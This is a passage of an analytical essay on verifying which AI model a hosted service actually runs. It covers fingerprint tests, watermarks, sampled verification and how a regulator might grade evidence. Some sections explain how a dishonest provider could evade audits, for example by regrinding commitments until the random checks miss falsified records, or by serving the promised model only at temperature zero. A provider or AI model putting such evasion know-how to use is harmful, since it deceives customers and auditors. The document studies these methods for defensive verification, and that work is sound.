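A mathematical result might seem to strengthen the second view. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) examine whether anyone can divide responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI agents that produced it together. They set out four axioms for a legitimate division.

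- *Attributability.* Only those whose actions affect the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a loop, in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. Each AI agent in a loop gets an autonomy score, which is the share of its behaviour that departs from what its human supervisor would have it do, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest of these scores. Some outcomes can be affected only by members of the loop, so by the first axiom nobody else can share responsibility for them. According to a preliminary lemma, nobody in the loop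 can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*.

If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When this is below 1, some of the responsibility is left unassigned. That happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. For a loop of three members, the horizon is about 0.67. At an autonomy score of 0.7, the three can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth is unassigned.

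The lemma appears to be false as stated. Suppose the only two possible outcomes are that a patient is harmed or unharmed. If nobody outside the loop can affect the chance of harm, they can't affect the chance of no harm either, so the lemma applies to both. At an autonomy score of 0.7, it would limit everyone's probability for each outcome to 0.3, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. The mistake seems to be inferring how probable an outcome is from how much someone knows about an agent's reasoning. An outcome that occurs 95 per cent of the time is easy to foresee without knowing anything about the reasoning behind it.

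Only a conditional claim remains. If nobody in a group could have foreseen an outcome at all well, and nobody may bear more responsibility than their foresight allows, their shares of responsibility may not add up to the whole. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the axioms.

Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem wouldn't cover the hospital's problem. In the paper's medical example, a diagnostic model, a treatment model and a doctor form a loop of three, and the lowest autonomy score is 0.175, far below the horizon. A simulated trading system scores 0.621, just below it. A group never reaches the horizon if people review what the AI produces and nothing flows back. The pharmacist asked a question and received an answer, so there may have been no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this confirms only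 the model's internal consistency and isn't evidence about real systems.

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that assigning only part of the responsibility might be enough. If the shares need only add up to some fraction γ, the horizon rises to 1 − γ/*n*. In a loop of three, requiring that half the responsibility be assigned puts the horizon at about 0.83, so the group with a score of 0.7 would pass. They reply that unassigned responsibility is indistinguishable from a failure of governance and that the law has consistently rejected partial allocation. Their evidence is joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But this is an awkward example, because two defendants who are each fully liable have shares that add up to 2. Joint and several liability avoids unassigned responsibility by dropping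 the rule that shares must add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the choice of γ is "normative, not mathematical".

More importantly, γ measures how much responsibility someone has assigned, not how strong the evidence is. A 90 per cent probability that the provider substituted the model does not mean the provider bears 90 per cent of the blame. The theorem assumes we know who the agents are and how each affected the outcome, so its gap would remain even if investigators identified every model with certainty. It gives no reason to think that statistical evidence is too weak for accountability. If it were sound, it would show that even complete attribution isn't always enough.

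### Evidence matched to the consequence

The third view starts from the fact that some accusations have more serious consequences than others. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint that identifies a model by comparing its answers with those of known models. Its short ethical statement says that claims about theft, licence violations or ancestry need corroborating evidence and an appeal process. The statement doesn't give reasons, but the method's limits suggest some. Identical responses to the test prompts don't establish that two models have the same weights or training history. The test is also much less reliable when the true source may be missing from its list of known models, and an improved filter still accepted about half of the unlisted models.

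The general argument can be put like this.

1. Some consequences do more harm than others when the evidence behind them turns out to be wrong, and some are harder to reverse.
2. Evidence that is good enough for a mild and reversible step may therefore be too weak for a severe one.
3. A mild step, such as a demand for records, can produce the stronger evidence that a severe step requires.
4. Weak evidence can therefore justify an inquiry. Sanctions need stronger evidence that the accused can contest, and permission to operate needs the strongest.

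Other institutions already grade evidence this way. When financial auditors give limited assurance, they state only that they found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more testing and lets them state that the accounts are fair. Many legal systems allow the police to question someone on a suspicion too weak to support a conviction. Some banks check the signatures on small cheques only after a dispute, because less money is at stake.

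For model substitution, a regulator might use three grades.

| Step | Evidence | Error to avoid most |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | One flag from a test with a known error rate | Overlooking a violation |
| Impose a sanction | Several flags, corroboration of a different kind and a chance to contest the finding | Punishing an honest provider |
| Give permission to operate | Checks that cover nearly all the relevant answers and rarely miss a violation | Overlooking a violation |

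Suppose the regulator audits 100 providers, ten of which substitute 1 per cent of their answers while the rest are honest. It checks 300 randomly chosen answers from each, using the test described earlier, which catches every substitute but wrongly flags one genuine answer in a thousand. If the regulator opens an inquiry into every provider with at least one flag, it will investigate about 33 providers, of which 23 will be honest. That may be acceptable if an inquiry means handing over some server logs, but it would be unjust to fine all 33.

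If the regulator fines only providers with at least three flags, it will fine about seven of them, and on average about one fine in twenty will fall on an honest provider. That share depends on how common cheating is. If only one of the hundred providers were cheating, more than a third of the fines would fall on honest ones. The estimate also assumes that false flags are independent. If a provider's unusual hardware keeps causing them, three flags are little better evidence than one, and corroboration has to come from outside the test, such as from billing records or an employee's testimony.

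The example also shows a problem with putting all three steps on a single scale from weak to strong, because evidence that is strong enough for a fine may be unsuitable for a licence. Waiting for three flags makes a fine more reliable, but it misses more than a third of the cheats. A regulator that used the same rule to decide who may operate would approve them. Sanctions require a test that rarely accuses the innocent, while permission requires one that rarely misses the guilty, and making a given test better at one usually makes it worse at the other.

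Another problem with the third view is that an inquiry can itself punish a provider, since a hospital may drop the provider as soon as it hears of an investigation. Bovens counted bad publicity as a consequence, and the provider would suffer it because of a single flag. Confidential inquiries would reduce this harm, but they would also prevent customers from learning about providers that really are cheating.

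An inquiry may also find no stronger evidence if the provider kept no logs and its machines produced no attestation. The case then stays at the first step, however suspicious it looks. A contract can address this by requiring the provider to keep records and treating missing records as a breach. The regulator or the hospital could then establish that the provider committed a specific breach without learning which model answered. This would satisfy the second view too, but the penalty would be for the missing records, and the patient would still have no proof of what caused the overdose.

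### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The first view depends on violators responding to the chance of a penalty. A provider that saves a little money on each substituted answer probably does, but someone who spreads propaganda from a country where no court can reach them has much less reason to. The second view matters most when the responsible party is unknown. It is a weaker objection to the hospital's use of statistical evidence, because the provider has already signed a contract. The third view depends on whether an inquiry can usually turn a weak suspicion into better evidence, which depends on what records providers keep. All three views also depend on how often the tests wrongly flag honest providers and whether they flag the same ones repeatedly.

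Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is which aim of accountability comes first. A policy that greatly reduces substitution succeeds as deterrence, but it fails as redress if it never establishes what happened to this patient. People may also disagree about how many honest providers it is acceptable to punish to deter dishonest ones. Küsters and colleagues allow almost none, while Feigenbaum and colleagues set no limit. A third disagreement is who should bear the loss when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that requires proof leaves it with the patient, while a rule that presumes wrongdoing when records are missing places it on the provider, which may have served the right model.

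## How statistical fingerprints identify a model and how often they err

Several recent fingerprint tests wrongly rejected fewer than 10 per cent of honest cases in their developers' own trials. Those rates apply to the models, providers and settings the developers chose, and other honest providers may behave quite differently.

### The basic test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that later researchers often use as a baseline. The auditor chooses prompts, ideally ones that resemble the customer's own work, then collects several answers to each from a trusted copy of the promised model and from the suspect service, using the same settings for both. The auditor can run the trusted copy if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, the hospital would have to treat another source, such as the developer's own service, as the trusted copy.

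The auditor then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Suppose the prompt asks for a number. The trusted copy answers 42 in 80 per cent of cases and 37 in the rest, while the suspect service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service with the same probability. To get the distance, the auditor adds the probabilities of a match within each source and subtracts twice the probability of a match between them, which gives 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The distance would be zero if the service gave each answer as often as the trusted copy does. Two long answers rarely match exactly, so for longer texts Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token.

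Two batches of answers from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new batches and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled distances are as large as the original, the auditor flags the service. This keeps the false-positive rate at about 5 per cent, provided an honest service gives exactly the same distribution of answers as the trusted copy.

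In simulations with 25 prompts, averaging ten answers each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A harder version, which compares characters instead of tokens, detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where power was about 75 per cent for some pairs. Cai and colleagues got far worse results for smaller models. Power against 8-bit copies was below 20 per cent and usually near 5 per cent, which is about how often the test would flag the real model.

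### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's service for one model. The endpoints came from nine providers and served four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

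Chance is very unlikely to explain this result. The researchers set the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, so if all 31 endpoints had matched one of the two versions, they would expect fewer than one false flag. Some of the differences were also large. One provider's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed, and say that they shared no results with any provider before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the work.

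A real difference need not be fraud. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One quantised its models, and the other reused stored answers to similar questions. A provider may also have updated the weights or set up the word-selection software wrongly. Cai and colleagues mention load balancing, in which a busy provider sends some requests to another version of the model. If the provider doesn't tell its customers, this is still substitution, but the motive is different. Whether a quantised copy counts as the promised model depends on what the provider promised, and a contract that gives only the model's name doesn't settle it.

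The statistical distance between two endpoints is also a poor predictor of how much the difference matters to the customer. In coding tests, it accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed.

### What counts as honest

A statistical test is designed to reject an assumption called the null hypothesis. Cai and colleagues' null hypothesis, which they label "Honest Provider", is that the service and the promised model have the same distribution of answers to every relevant prompt. An honest provider can fail to meet this definition by using a different default temperature (a setting that controls how often the model chooses less likely words), penalising repeated words, or adding a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, before the customer's question. More data makes the problem worse. With enough answers, a sensitive test will detect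 even a trivial difference, so a very thorough auditor would almost certainly flag an honest provider with slightly unusual settings.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single trusted copy with a list of honest settings. The auditor needs the promised model's weights and uses them to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long, and at each position the model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one token and a 10 per cent chance of choosing a rarer one. On average the model would choose the rarer token 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with 20 rarer tokens is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and API-TAIL counts any answer more than 3 above it as atypical.

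A higher temperature would also produce more of the rarer words, but it would do so in every answer. The auditor therefore looks for the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. If the rarer word has a probability of 15 per cent at that temperature, the answer with 20 rarer words is 1.4 standard deviations above average and no longer counts as atypical. Answers from a different model tend to stay atypical at any temperature.

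To set a threshold, the auditor runs the promised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of atypical answers that an honest batch would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 atypical answers in a batch of 200.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and for possible substitutes. They reached the honest endpoints through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. Their audit's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. When 10 per cent of the answers were substituted, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When they adjusted Gao and colleagues'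 test to tolerate the same variation among honest endpoints, it caught none of the 10 per cent substitutions they tried.

The three settings with lower power all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release just before the promised model. In one of them, power never exceeded 7 per cent, even when the audit used 400 requests and a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. This is a serious gap because an older release is one of the substitutes a provider is most likely to have. Low rates of substitution are also hard to detect. If the hospital's provider substituted 1 per cent of its answers, 200 requests would return about two substituted answers, too few to exceed any threshold by themselves.

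The false-positive rate of 6.9 per cent depends on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues classified endpoints using the providers' published information and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so nobody independently confirmed that all 26 honest endpoints ran the promised model. They also set aside ten endpoints that compressed the model to 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. In audits with long answers, API-TAIL flagged six of these ten more than 10 per cent of the time, including one that it flagged 99 per cent of the time. All ten may have been running the promised model, and an auditor who counts them as honest would find a much higher false-positive rate.

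The false-positive rate also depends on which settings the researchers included. When they removed the five configurations that penalise repeated words, the highest false-positive rate on short Qwen answers rose from 3.5 to 26.9 per cent. The endpoint at risk belonged to Qwen's own developer, and the researchers knew from an earlier study that it applied such a penalty. An honest provider with a quirk that nobody has studied would not have this protection. On long answers, the test flagged one honest Gemma endpoint 6.9 per cent of the time and the other eight less than 1 per cent of the time, so repeated audits would keep exposing the same provider to a higher risk of false alarms.

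### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares much shorter answers. The test gives a model ten small requests in each of four languages, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked for the number 30 times, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

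Bruckner collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The distance between two sets of answers runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from two different models 0.46 apart. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejects 7.3 per cent of true claims about a model's identity and accepts the same share of false ones. Using only eight of the 40 prompts, which takes about 120 one-word answers, raises both rates to 10.6 per cent.

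These figures come from favourable conditions. The two halves of a model's answers came from the same mix of providers over the same period, whereas an actual audit compares a trusted copy on one system with a suspect on another. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and the typical distance between them was 0.23. Ten pairs were further apart than the 5th percentile of distances between different models. An auditor who used that distance as the threshold, so as to accept only 5 per cent of false claims, would reject these ten, or 29 per cent of the supposedly identical pairs. Some of the ten may have involved real substitution, so the false-positive rate for honest providers could be anywhere up to 29 per cent. Bruckner overstates the result in saying that these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, because 95 per cent of pairs of distinct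 models also lie beyond the threshold.

### Choosing from a list

Checking whether a service runs the model it claims is easier than identifying which model it runs. If an auditor used Bruckner's threshold to compare one endpoint with the 164 other models in the study, about 12 would pass as a match on average. An investigator with no claim to check, as with the printed sheet in the ward, therefore needs a method that ranks the candidates.

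DistDNA, a fingerprint from Hu and colleagues, matches an unknown model to one of 115 candidates. The auditor asks the unknown model 20 questions, four times each, and software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the auditor compares the distribution of these answers with those in eight stored sets of reference answers per candidate, then picks the candidate with the closest set. Chance variation in the answers inflates the measured distances, but Hu and colleagues prove that doubling the number of answers per question, for both the unknown model and the reference sets, halves the average amount this variation adds to the squared distance.

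DistDNA identified the right candidate 81 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent with a trained classifier. The stored answers come from several temperature settings because settings can affect a fingerprint as much as the choice of model does. In a preliminary experiment, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more than switching to another model in the same family did. The accuracy figures assume that the right model is on the list. The filter for unlisted models lets through about half of their samples and rejects about 4 per cent of the listed models' samples.

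A coding agent is a language model working inside a harness, a program that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. Coding agents need a different approach because the text an auditor sees depends on the harness as well as the model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a system that fingerprints what the agent does. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one version, the first test run fails because of a temporary fault, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again, investigates the cause or starts changing the code. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and selects the known model that fits them best.

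With 24 candidates, LIDAR identified the right model between 91 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the harness. Wang and colleagues then cut the list to 16 and also tested LIDAR on four models that were not on the list. It correctly identified listed models 71 to 76 per cent of the time and misidentified unlisted models as listed ones 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Dividing the calibration data differently reduced these misidentifications to 2.5 per cent, but correct identifications of listed models fell to 59 per cent. LIDAR also needs separate reference data for each harness, and Wang and colleagues did not test agents that use more than one model.

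The table sets out the main error rates. They are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested different models and different kinds of change.

| Test | Evidence for one audit | Right model rejected | Wrong model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | about 250 answers | 5% by design | median of 23% for altered versions |
| API-TAIL, with 10% of answers substituted | 200 answers | at most 6.9% on each honest endpoint | at most 31% in 13 settings, 58 to 100% in the other three |
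| One-word answers | up to 600 answers | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| DistDNA | 80 answers | 4% | 52% of samples from unlisted models |
| LIDAR | six short coding runs | 24 to 29%, including wrong names | 12 to 15% of samples from unlisted models |

### Similar behaviour and shared ancestry

Hu and colleagues caution that a close match between two models' answers doesn't prove that they have the same weights or that a developer made one from the other. For instance, a developer can train a new model on another model's answers without access to that model's weights. Even a perfect match in DistDNA would cover only the questions asked and the aspects of meaning that its software captures.

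Bruckner's results show that inferring a model's ancestry can be unreliable. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour matched the documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. Further training can hide a real relationship. For example, the method failed on a Llama 3.3 model that Nvidia had trained further, because the model was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

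An apparent relationship between two models is harder to interpret. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an openly available Qwen model, about the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and accuses nobody. It is a good reason to ask Writer how it made the model, but proving shared weights would require examining the weights, and proving ancestry would require training records or other evidence of the model's development.

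### Watermarks

A watermark needs the provider's help, because the provider has to change how the model chooses words. In the scheme from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as green, and the model slightly favours green tokens as it writes. A detector with the key then counts them. If a text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and unmarked text would be green a fraction γ of the time, the score is

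*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Unmarked text would contain at least 130 green tokens about once in 75,000 times. If a text of 20 tokens has the same proportion of green ones, 13 in all, *z* is only 1.3, and unmarked text would contain at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. A line of dosing advice on a printed sheet could easily be too short for a reliable result.

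The calculation wrongly assumes that the tokens in a text are independent. If a drug's name happens to be green and appears 15 times, the detector counts it 15 times, although the writer chose the subject only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a new green list at each position, based on the previous token. Another remedy is to measure the average and standard deviation on real text instead of taking them from the formula.

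*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. A green list shared by all of a provider's models can show that one of them wrote a text but not which one, so this system gives each model its own secret list, with limited overlap between lists. The auditor checks the list for the model the provider claims to have used, and can compare scores across lists to find the most likely source. The watermark goes into the short summary of reasoning that some services show beside an answer, so the answer itself changes little. However, if the service generates the summary and the answer separately, a match in the summary does not prove which model wrote the answer.

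The theoretical paper *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks* offers a standard for judging such schemes. The standard uses a hypothetical ledger that permanently records every prompt to the model and every response from it. An ideal attribution mechanism applies a fixed rule to the ledger to decide whether to attribute a text to the model. The rule might be to attribute any text that shares at least 50 consecutive tokens with a recorded response. The mechanism's decisions involve no chance, so they can serve as the correct answers. A watermark is faithful to the extent that a detector without the ledger reaches the same decisions.

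Error rates tend to blur the question of which texts should count as a model's output with the question of how reliably a detector recognises them. If a nurse rewrites the model's dosing advice in her own words, people may disagree about whether the attribution rule should still treat the model as the source. Once they settle the rule, they can test whether the watermark detector classifies the rewritten text as the rule requires. A provider that kept a ledger of its model's outputs could answer many queries about a text by looking it up, without any statistics.

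### Trials that would settle the error rates

Most of these error rates describe providers that are not trying to avoid detection, and many fingerprints fail against a party determined to defeat them. Even for ordinary providers, each test's developers chose most of the conditions under which they evaluated it. Mei and colleagues fixed their thresholds before scoring any responses from the commercial services, which is good practice, but they had already studied one of the endpoints.

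A better trial would be blind. Someone unconnected with the test would assemble endpoints from providers that its developers had never examined. Some endpoints would run the promised model with unusual but permitted settings, and others would use a different model for some of the answers. The developers would submit their verdicts before learning which endpoints had made substitutions. Tests that choose from a list of candidate models need a similar trial with many unlisted models, including some from families not on the list. Wang and colleagues' four unlisted models all came from families already on the list, which makes them difficult cases, but four models are too few to give a general error rate.

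*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) gives one small example of attribution. In August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Three days later, Xi linked it to GLM-5.3, a line of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, based on its published specifications and how it divided text into tokens. Three days after that, the official announcement identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash, a variant Xi had not predicted. Three unrelated models had also appeared to match on short prompts, and only longer texts ruled them out. One success can't establish an error rate, but two features of Xi's method would be useful in a larger trial. It allows an auditor to answer "cannot attribute", and Xi recommends publishing a commitment to each prediction beforehand so that nobody can change it later.

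The trial would also have to include many providers, because a test that errs on one honest provider may do so every time. If the test flagged none of 26 randomly chosen honest providers, it could still consistently flag up to 11 per cent of all honest providers, at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.89^26 is about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 honest providers, again with none flagged. The 165 models in Bruckner's study came from only 53 providers.

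## How sampled verification works and what it bounds

Unlike a fingerprint test, sampled verification requires the provider to keep records of its computations and let an auditor inspect a small random sample of them. The auditor can then test how the provider produced particular answers, and a short formula gives the probability that a given number of checks will expose a given amount of cheating.

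### Commit, select, check

Suppose the hospital's contract requires sampled verification. The procedure has three steps.

1. *Commit.* The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights before the service starts. With every answer, it also sends a commitment to its record of the computation.
2. *Select.* An auditor picks some of the answers at random, in a way that the provider could not have predicted.
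3. *Check.* The provider opens the records for those answers. The auditor replays the computation and compares the results, or the provider supplies a proof that it did the computation correctly.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind for models whose weights are secret. The record holds the scores the model gave to possible next tokens and takes up about a kilobyte per token. The provider can delete it if nobody requests an audit within a set period. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer and its commitment, and only then identifies itself and demands a proof.

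Keeping the records slowed the service by at most 1 per cent. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because few answers need one. The prototype produced its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor, so it needs no special graphics processors but still requires trust in a chip maker.

The provider has to commit to its records before the auditor selects which ones to check. Otherwise, a provider that used a cheap model can wait for the selection, run the promised model over the text of the selected answers, and hand over the resulting scores as if it had recorded them at the time. Because the auditor selects only a few answers, the provider keeps nearly all the money it saved. An earlier commitment prevents this because the provider can then open only the record it made originally. That record may still be false, so the auditor has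 to check it.

The selection must also be out of the provider's control. Some protocols avoid the need for an outside auditor by calculating the selection from the commitment itself. The result looks random, but the provider can calculate it too before it sends anything. If the selection would expose a false record, the provider can alter the record slightly, make a new commitment and check whether the new selection misses the false parts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on GPT-2, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Suppose a computation has 25 parts, two of them false, and the rule selects 20. A single random selection would have a 1 in 30 chance of missing both false parts. A provider that could keep retrying would need 30 attempts on average, which would take less than half a second.

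The selection should therefore depend on something the provider cannot know when it commits. This could be a random number from the auditor or from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times. Lim and Yong add that someone must register exactly one commitment per request before the number appears. Otherwise, the provider could register several and later use whichever one was not selected. A provider might also refuse to open a selected record, so the contract has to specify what happens then.

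In decentralised networks, strangers are paid to answer requests on their own computers, and there may be no auditor whom everyone trusts. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has other computers in the network check the work. A verifiable random function, whose outputs nobody can predict but anyone can confirm, chooses the checkers and the parts of the record that they compare. Checkers must commit to their own results before they see anyone else's, which stops them from copying. The network also sends original requests and checks in the same format, so a computer can't distinguish them. The scheme assumes that a majority of all the checkers in the network are honest.

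Replay takes less computation than producing the original answer, because a model must write an answer one token at a time but can process an existing text all at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1 per cent of the original computation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a speed advantage of only three to five times, which would put the figure at 20 to 33 per cent. Even at the higher estimate, a few hundred checks are feasible.

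An auditor can apply the same procedure to training. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client that pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The two parties first fix the data, the starting model and the settings. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the process. It then seals the whole sequence under a single short value. A random number selects the steps to check only after the sequence is sealed, and the auditor replays each one from the nearest earlier saved state.

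In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor selected ten of 100 steps. It rejected the run at a step recorded as leaving the weights unchanged, because replaying that step changed them. The prototype drew its random numbers locally instead of using a public beacon. This kind of audit gives some evidence about a model's history, which proofs of inference don't cover, but a pass applies only to the stretches of training the auditor replayed.

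### The chance of catching a violation

Let *a* be the share of requests on which the provider breaks the rules, *d* the chance that a check of such a request exposes the violation, and *N* the number of checks. A single random check finds a violation only if it lands on an affected request and then detects the problem, which has probability *a*·*d*. It finds nothing with probability 1 − *a*·*d*. If the checks are independent, all *N* find nothing with probability (1 − *a*·*d*)^*N*. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

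1 − (1 − *a*·*d*)^*N*.

In the earlier audit of 300 answers, *a* was 0.01 and *d* was 1. Guo and colleagues show that sampling can still work with a much weaker check. In their example, the provider cheats on a tenth of requests, so *a* is 0.1, and each check catches a violation only one time in a hundred, so *d* is 0.01. A single check therefore detects cheating with probability 0.001. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection, *N* must be ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

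The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, 3,000 checks are negligible, but for the hospital they would cover 3 per cent of a year's answers. When *a*·*d* is small, 95 per cent detection takes roughly 3/(*a*·*d*) checks, so halving either *a* or *d* doubles the number of checks needed.

Guo and colleagues also measured *d* on four open models. Their test recalculates the scores at high precision and counts the positions where the recorded scores differ greatly. It detected a smaller substitute model in 42 to 99 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When the provider ran the right model at 8-bit precision, the test detected this in only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of answers. The formula gives the following numbers of checks, based on the lowest figure for each violation.

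| Violation | Share of requests affected | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 70 |
| Smaller model | 1% | about 710 |
| 8-bit version | 10% | about 2,300 |
| 8-bit version | 1% | about 23,000 |

These numbers assume that the auditor acts on a single flag, which would be unwise if honest answers sometimes cause flags. The test flagged none of the few thousand honest answers that Guo and colleagues tried. By extrapolating from the most extreme honest scores, they estimated a false-positive rate below one in 100,000. At exactly one in 100,000, an honest provider facing 3,000 checks a day would receive about 11 false flags a year.

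They therefore propose rejecting a provider only after four or more flags in one day. An honest provider's daily risk of rejection is then less than one in ten million. But in the example with *a* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.01, this threshold also lowers the chance of catching the cheat on any one day from 95 to about 35 per cent. A provider that kept cheating at the same rate for 30 days would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of never being caught.

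The 10 per cent value for *a* is an assumption. Guo and colleagues reason that a provider profits from cheating only if it cheats on a sizeable share of requests. That is plausible for a provider trying to cut its computing bill, although the share needed to make cheating profitable also depends on the penalty.

### Separating rounding from cheating

Rerunning a prompt seldom reproduces even an honest provider's answer exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one question through the same model and software 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures the size of each disagreement instead of requiring an exact match.

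Serving software commonly chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers are all generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. The verifier runs the promised model over the question and answer, then compares the total for each token in the answer with the highest total at that position. Suppose the answer contains "twice", and the verifier calculates a total of 7.29 for "twice" and 7.31 for "two", the highest. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. If the total for "twice" were 3.31, the gap would be 4 and rounding would be a poor explanation. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

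Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, so a dishonest provider can change little without being detected. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit versions from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing only the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until its tokens' average probability looks right defeats a simpler test based on that average, but it did not defeat Token-DiFR.

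A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, which the provider must send with its answers. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit versions of the model. The test cannot show that the promised model wrote the text, because a provider could run that model over text from any source. But that would take as much computation as the provider was trying to avoid, so the test removes most of the reason to cheat.

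Even with these results, it is still hard to define an honest provider. For the largest model, honest runs on different graphics processors varied enough to hide a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Hugging Face's program for running models, which is also widely used, differed from the reference about as much as the version with 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face program out of their main set of honest runs, so an honest provider that used it could fail the test. They say that customers must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

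The detection results also come from batches in which every token had the same fault. If a provider substituted one answer in ten, averaging over all the answers would weaken the evidence. The auditor could test each answer separately, but *d* would then depend on the answer's length. A 300-token answer is long enough to expose a 4-bit model but not the compressed working memory.

Replay of this kind requires the model's weights, so outside customers can use it only for open models. It also requires the provider to reveal the seed and its method of choosing tokens. An auditor without the seed can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice. A dishonest provider could then serve the right model only at temperature zero, a setting few ordinary customers may use.

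### Sampling within one answer

For a very large model, proving even one answer in full can take a lot of computation. Lim and Yong therefore apply sampling within the computation of a single answer. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. It then proves a random selection of chunks, plus the first and last, which tie the computation to the question and the answer.

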